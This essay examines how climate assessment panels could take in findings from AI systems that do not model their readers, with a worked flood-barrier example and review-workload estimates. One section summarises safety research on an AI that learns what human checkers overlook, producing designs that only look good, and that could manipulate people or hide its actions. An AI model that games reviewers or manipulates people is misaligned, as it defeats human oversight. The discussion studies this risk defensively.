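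Such small changes matter in an assessment, where authors may spend an hour of an approval session on one verb. They are also easy to miss, because the sentence still reads well. The UN's scientific panel on AI has warned that "producing fluent text is easier than producing factual text", as allAfrica's *New Initiative Targets AI and Reliable Climate Change Information* reports. Companies have since replaced most of the models in both studies, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes, so an assessment body would have to repeat the tests on the model it planned to use.

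A report by UNESCO and University College London, presented at the COP31 climate summit in November 2026, tested how language models handle climate questions. They answered 90% correctly, but made more mistakes in less widely used languages and could abandon well-established findings when a user objected, according to Al Bayan's *مخاوف من رسم الذكاء الاصطناعي للسياسات المناخية*. The newspaper doesn't report how often they abandoned findings. Even if this happened only occasionally, it would be a serious fault in a system that helped authors answer government comments, since many of those are objections. A climate model that gives a figure of 3°C will give it again when run with the same settings, even if a delegate objects that it is too high.

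## Taking in results from an AI that does not model its readers

Climate models contain nothing about the people who read their results, and some researchers want to build far more capable AI systems with the same limitation. If they built one, someone else would have to work out what its findings mean for decisions such as a minister's choice about a flood barrier.

### Why researchers proposed it

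The idea comes from research on AI safety. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant, both then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagine asking a very capable AI to design a transit system for a new city. Engineers first try it on data from fake cities, and the designs look reasonable. If the AI models people, it may have produced a design that works or one that only looks good to people. The engineers can't easily tell which, because they check the design with the same human judgement that the AI has modelled. If the AI contains no such model, a design that looks good is more likely to work.

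Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose half of an AI's designs are good, and engineers approve 90% of the good ones. If the AI has no information about the engineers, they also approve 20% of the bad ones, so the chance that an approved design is good is

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2} \approx 0.82$$

If the AI has learned what engineers overlook, they might approve 80% of the bad designs. The chance that an approved design is good then falls to 53%, so the engineers learn almost nothing by checking.

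Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that an AI with a good psychological model of people could manipulate them by predicting their mistakes or hiding what it was doing. A programming error in such a system would therefore be more dangerous than the same error in a system with no information about people.

Leaving people out of what the AI models probably does not solve the problem completely. If reviewers reject a flawed design and the developers adjust the AI until a design passes, the whole process still favours designs that pass. An assessment body could cause this by returning a draft with a note that officials had found it alarming. To keep the check independent, the body would have to send back only technical queries.

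In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a version of such an AI, called STEM AI. Its developers would train it only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which let people inspect a model's internal computations, to make sure it stayed within those subjects. Hubinger thought it could bring large benefits, such as in predicting how proteins fold, but he doubted that it would be useful for enough other things and warned that it might build further models that did represent people. Narrow programs that predict protein shapes already come close to the idea, but the most capable general systems don't, because they learn mainly from human writing, which is full of information about people.

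Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. It could still model people, since explaining why someone wrote a sentence means representing what that person believed and wanted. An assessment body might therefore be able to ask it how officials would read a paragraph, which it couldn't usefully ask a STEM AI.

### How AI systems persuade people

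Persuasion has become a more pressing worry since 2019. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems were reliably more persuasive than expert humans, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters. This held even when the experts chose their own issues, did research in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses.

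The AI's advantage seems to have come from supplying more information, faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that had to write replies at human speed and length. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a March 2026 paper, reviews earlier work that supports this explanation, including a 2025 study in which factual detail mattered much more than tailoring messages to the individual. But a 2024 study found that messages tailored to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones.

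If an AI persuades mainly through the information it gives, removing a profile of the reader may not make it much less persuasive. But these experiments don't test an AI without an audience model, because language models learn from human writing which arguments people tend to find convincing, even without information about a particular reader. An AI trained only on physics would lack even this general knowledge. It would probably be worse at manipulating people, but nobody seems to have measured how much worse.

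Panels can also protect themselves in ways that a voter in an online chat cannot, by limiting the length of what they accept and taking a month to reply. They should probably do both even if an AI does not model its readers, because 300 pages of calculations can still wear reviewers down.

### The argument in four steps

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that it isn't obvious how to put a system without human models to good use. People would have to turn useful tasks into precise ones that don't depend on knowledge of humans. Assessment bodies already do some of this work, which suggests the following argument:

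1. A finding can inform a government's decision only if someone fits it to the officials who will use it.
2. Assessment bodies do this fitting.
3. They already do it for findings whose producers didn't have officials in mind.
4. So the lack of an audience model in an AI doesn't by itself stop a government from using its findings.

The opening premise is slightly too strong, since the Brazilian mayors changed their estimates after seeing single results. This exception helps the argument because it means some findings need less adapting than others. The second premise is true, but the bodies don't always do the job well. Most readers misunderstood the IPCC's words for probability, and British MPs did no better than chance on one of its main findings. An AI without a model of its audience would neither cause nor correct these mistakes.

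Climate models are the best support for the third premise. RAINS, the acid rain model, is a weaker example than it looks. The program had no model of its audience, but its builders showed it to negotiators while developing it, and the people who decided what it would calculate had an audience in mind.

The conclusion is modest. It doesn't follow that an AI's findings are right, or that anyone can afford to check them.

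### Five objections

The argument leaves out that scientists write for other scientists. A glaciologist with no minister in mind still defines her terms, cites earlier work and points out what will surprise her colleagues, so the panel starts with a text that its members can read. AI output may be harder to read. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations for fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believe the 166-page proof is correct but have learned very little from it. "The paper is not written for humans," said Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University.

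A fixed format can do some of what the glaciologist does for her colleagues. Modelling groups deliver climate results in a common form with agreed units, designed by people who knew what specialists would need. The Navier–Stokes proof came from a company that builds its models on human writing, so a model of the audience does not guarantee a readable result. This objection shows that a panel may need far more time for an AI's findings than for a colleague's, but not that the panel can't use them.

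Human authors can also answer questions, as James Hansen did for the Charney panel and IPCC authors do in front of delegates. An AI that doesn't model its readers couldn't work out what a worried delegate meant, but it wouldn't need to, because IPCC authors already answer questions about thousands of studies they didn't write. The panel needs the AI only for technical questions, such as how the result changes if the ocean warms by 0.4°C instead of 0.6°C.

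A panel can repeat an AI system's work only if it can run the system. Outsiders can't run the model OpenAI used for a large set of mathematical results in October 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the company also didn't release the prompts or the computing time for each problem. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland thinks people should treat claims that a single AI agent solved a problem in one attempt as unverified until others can repeat the work. An assessment body could reasonably refuse to rely on a finding unless its members had access to the system until the body's report came out.

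Choosing a useful question is a harder problem, because it takes knowledge of the people who need the answer. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 mathematical problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical implications of any of the results, although he expects some to follow once mathematicians understand the ideas. A government can avoid a poor choice of question by having people write the statement of task and give the AI only the physical part of it. That part can still contain some information about people, since a task that asks about rises above 66 cm at one point on the coast suggests that someone has built something there. Kumar and Garrabrant accept that even abstract puzzles contain traces of the people who set them, so independence is a matter of degree.

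Separating out the physics works when officials know what to ask, but it doesn't help with dangers they haven't thought of. In the Charney report, people rather than the models supplied the warning against waiting. A panel using an AI that does not model its readers would likewise need members to check the AI's results for things nobody had asked for.

A company can answer for its AI's results, although some critics would say that nobody does, whereas a scientist who publishes a mistake may lose her reputation. OpenAI withdrew three of its October manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), and keeps earlier versions public when it corrects others. But it accepts only limited responsibility. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*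 (2026) reports that the company describes the manuscripts as raw research data, not polished papers, and admits that some may contain errors.

A panel that signs a report takes responsibility for it, which an AI can't do. This works well as long as the members sign only for what they have checked, and that condition limits how much AI output one panel can use.

Finally, the people who translate the findings gain power. If an AI reports a 12% chance of a flood and four people decide whether the minister reads "12%", "unlikely" or "more than double the previous estimate", their views can shape what she does. People who translate human research can also influence decisions this way, but the researcher can protest, as Kristie Ebi did over the US climate working group's report. An AI that does not model its readers couldn't notice that an official had got the wrong impression.

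Publishing the AI's full output beside the translation would let outsiders compare the two. A body could also have two teams translate the same output separately and see where they differ. Neither measure helps much if the only people who can read the output are a handful of specialists at the company that built the AI. I think these measures only partly answer the objection.

Mathematicians already have the beginnings of such a go-between. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts an advisory group on mathematics and AI, which OpenAI formed, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. The group asked AI companies to publish results promptly, disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind them, and avoid using them as marketing. It called the October release the beginning, not the completion, of human understanding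 of the work, according to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*. In September, the group had said that it did not approve of companies testing closed models on hard research problems, and OpenAI published the results of such tests a week later. An assessment body would have more leverage over a company that wanted governments to use its findings, because the body could leave those findings out of its report.

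### One finding from task to approval

Suppose an AI trained only on physics and engineering calculates that a ridge holding back an Antarctic glacier is less stable than anyone thought. It estimates a 12% chance that the sea will rise by more than 66 cm at the barrier by 2070, compared with the panel's earlier estimate of 5%. Its output is a file of probabilities for points on a grid. The table shows how this invented finding would move through an IPCC-style process.

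| Step | What someone must know about readers | Who supplies it | What fails if this is left to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the task | The barrier copes with 66 cm, and the minister must decide by 2055 | Ministry officials and the body's staff | The AI calculates an average for the whole ocean, which is no use for the barrier |
| Choosing the experts | Whom the ministry and the people behind the barrier will trust | The body's staff, after public comment | Nobody on the panel knows the city, and residents reject the report |
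| Accepting the evidence | Very little; the panel has to find out whether the result is right | Glaciologists who rerun the calculation | Without the data and assumptions, the panel can't use the 12% |
| Agreeing a judgement | A missed flood would cost the minister more than an early wall | Panel members, after asking the ministry | The report gives one best estimate and leaves out the worst case |
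| Wording the finding | "Unlikely" makes people think of reasons why a flood won't happen | Authors who have tested the sentence on officials | The minister reads a 12% chance as a reason to wait |
| Expert and government review | Which claims critics will dispute, and why | Reviewers, and authors who answer them | Objections get replies that miss the point |
| Approval | Which wording each delegation can accept | Delegates, authors and the chair | A government blocks the sentence, and nobody can offer another |

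People already supply the knowledge about readers at every step. A glaciologist who had found the same ridge would also leave most of these jobs to others, although at a scoping meeting she might suggest a question the officials had missed.

The panel depends on the AI most when deciding whether to accept the evidence, and for that it needs data, assumptions and repeatable calculations. An AI that provided these but did not model its readers would be more useful to the panel than one that wrote a graceful summary for the minister but couldn't show where the 12% came from.

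### Proofs, forecasts and estimates of risk

How much a panel must trust an AI depends on what the AI produces. A mathematical proof or an engineering design requires the least trust, because people can check it without knowing how the AI arrived at it. If the AI designs a stronger gate for the barrier, engineers can calculate the loads themselves, then build a small version and test it in a tank. They still have to ask whether the design solves the right problem, since a gate that can hold back the sea but takes nine hours to close would be useless in a storm that arrives in six.

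A forecast from an opaque model is harder to accept. Nobody can check the 12% against the sea level in 2070 before the minister has to decide. The panel could ask the developers to train the model on data up to 2000 and compare its forecasts with what the ice did afterwards, but it would need many forecasts to learn much. Among 100 events that the model rates at 10%, about 10 should happen. If the true rate is 20%, about 20 will happen, and chance would usually shift either total by only three or four. With ten events, the panel would expect one or two, a difference too small to notice. A good record on next year's melting is also weak evidence about a collapse, which has never happened since measurements began.

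The panel should therefore treat the 12% as the Charney panel treated a single model run, as one piece of evidence that the panel can adjust up or down for reasons it can explain. If the model is too opaque for anyone to find those reasons, the panel could mention the figure as a possibility to investigate, but should not replace its own estimate with that figure.

Some estimates of risk also depend on values. Suppose a flood in 2070 would cost $10 billion, and the minister would have to pay $600 million in 2055 to raise the barrier. At 12%, the expected loss is $1.2 billion, but it comes fifteen years after the payment. Governments usually count future money for less, using a yearly discount rate $r$:

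$$\text{value in 2055} = \frac{\$1.2 \text{ billion}}{(1+r)^{15}}$$

Discounted at 2% a year, the loss is worth about $890 million in 2055, so raising the barrier pays for itself, but it doesn't at 5%, when the loss is worth about $580 million. The choice between the two rates depends partly on how much people in 2055 owe to people in 2070, which can't be determined from physics. The $10 billion figure involves a similar choice if it includes a dollar value for lives.

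An AI that does not model its readers has no basis for choosing a rate on the minister's behalf. An AI that modelled her could guess the rate she would prefer, but she might then mistake her own preference for a scientific finding. In either case, the panel should ask for the result at several rates and let her choose. For estimates like this one, not modelling readers may even help, because it is harder to overlook that someone still has to choose the rate.

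### Whether people could keep up

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, which show how much work AI results could create for human reviewers. The manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that an average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The AI that produced them probably could model its readers, but like the system in the proposal, it produced technical results that someone else would have to check and explain.

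If each manuscript took an expert 60 hours to review, all 722 would take 43,320 hours, or about 24 years for one person working 1,800 hours a year. Reviewers would spend twenty hours for every hour the model spent. The 60 hours is an assumption. At 20 hours each the work would take 8 years, and at 200 hours it would take 80. The higher figures are plausible for the longest papers. The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) quotes The Economist as saying that many run to more than 100 pages, and the mathematician Melissa Lee writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that journals can take years to review long technical papers. A colleague of hers found one of the manuscripts so unintelligible that, as an editor, he would have thrown it away.

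Formal proof checking could save much of this time. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language, and a computer then checks every step. OpenAI said it had done this for 300 main results, or about 42%, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). The Economist counted only 127 papers with such code. The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew were among those without Lean proofs, as the newsletter writer thezvi notes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

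A reviewer with a Lean proof still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem, because a valid proof may answer a different question. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI models, had an AI translate 18 problems into Lean and warned that the translations, though fairly simple, might contain errors. A reviewer must also find out whether the result is new. Experts told Scientific American that two of ten results OpenAI published in August used recent ideas from other mathematicians without properly citing them, which a Lean check would not reveal.

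Suppose checking the steps of the proof takes 45 of the 60 hours, and the statement, the sources and what the result means take the other 15. Lean would save only the 45 hours spent on the steps.

| Manuscripts with a Lean proof | Hours of review | Working years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43,320 | 24 |
| 127 (The Economist's count) | 37,605 | 21 |
| 300 (OpenAI's count) | 29,820 | 17 |
| All 722 | 10,830 | 6 |

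Formal proofs could save even more reading. For the ten results in August, a reader could read twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages, according to *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a blog post by the software company noze. Writing the Lean version need not take people long either. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's model spent about 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes solution, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17. An assessment body could therefore ask a company for a formal proof before its own members reviewed the result.

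No government needs a report on all 722 manuscripts. A government might ask whether any of them threatens the encryption that protects online banking, since that encryption relies on mathematical problems being too hard to solve quickly. A statement of task limited to that question would save a panel more time than the proof-checking software Lean would. The panel could spend an hour on each manuscript to see whether it bears on the question, then 60 hours on each of the 20 that did. That comes to 1,922 hours, which six people could finish in just over two months.

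Panels also save time by relying on others' checks. The IPCC's sixth assessment drew on 66,000 sources. Checking them all, at 60 hours per source, would have taken its 782 authors nearly three years of full-time work. They didn't need to do this because journals had already reviewed most of the papers. A company that publishes hundreds of results at once, before any journal has seen them, leaves the checking to whoever wants to use them.

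Mathematics is also an unusually easy case, because a computer can check a proof. If an AI produced 722 papers on how ice sheets behave, no program could confirm that they were right. Reviewers would have to compare each paper with measurements of real ice, and for some glaciers a government would first have to fund the measurements.
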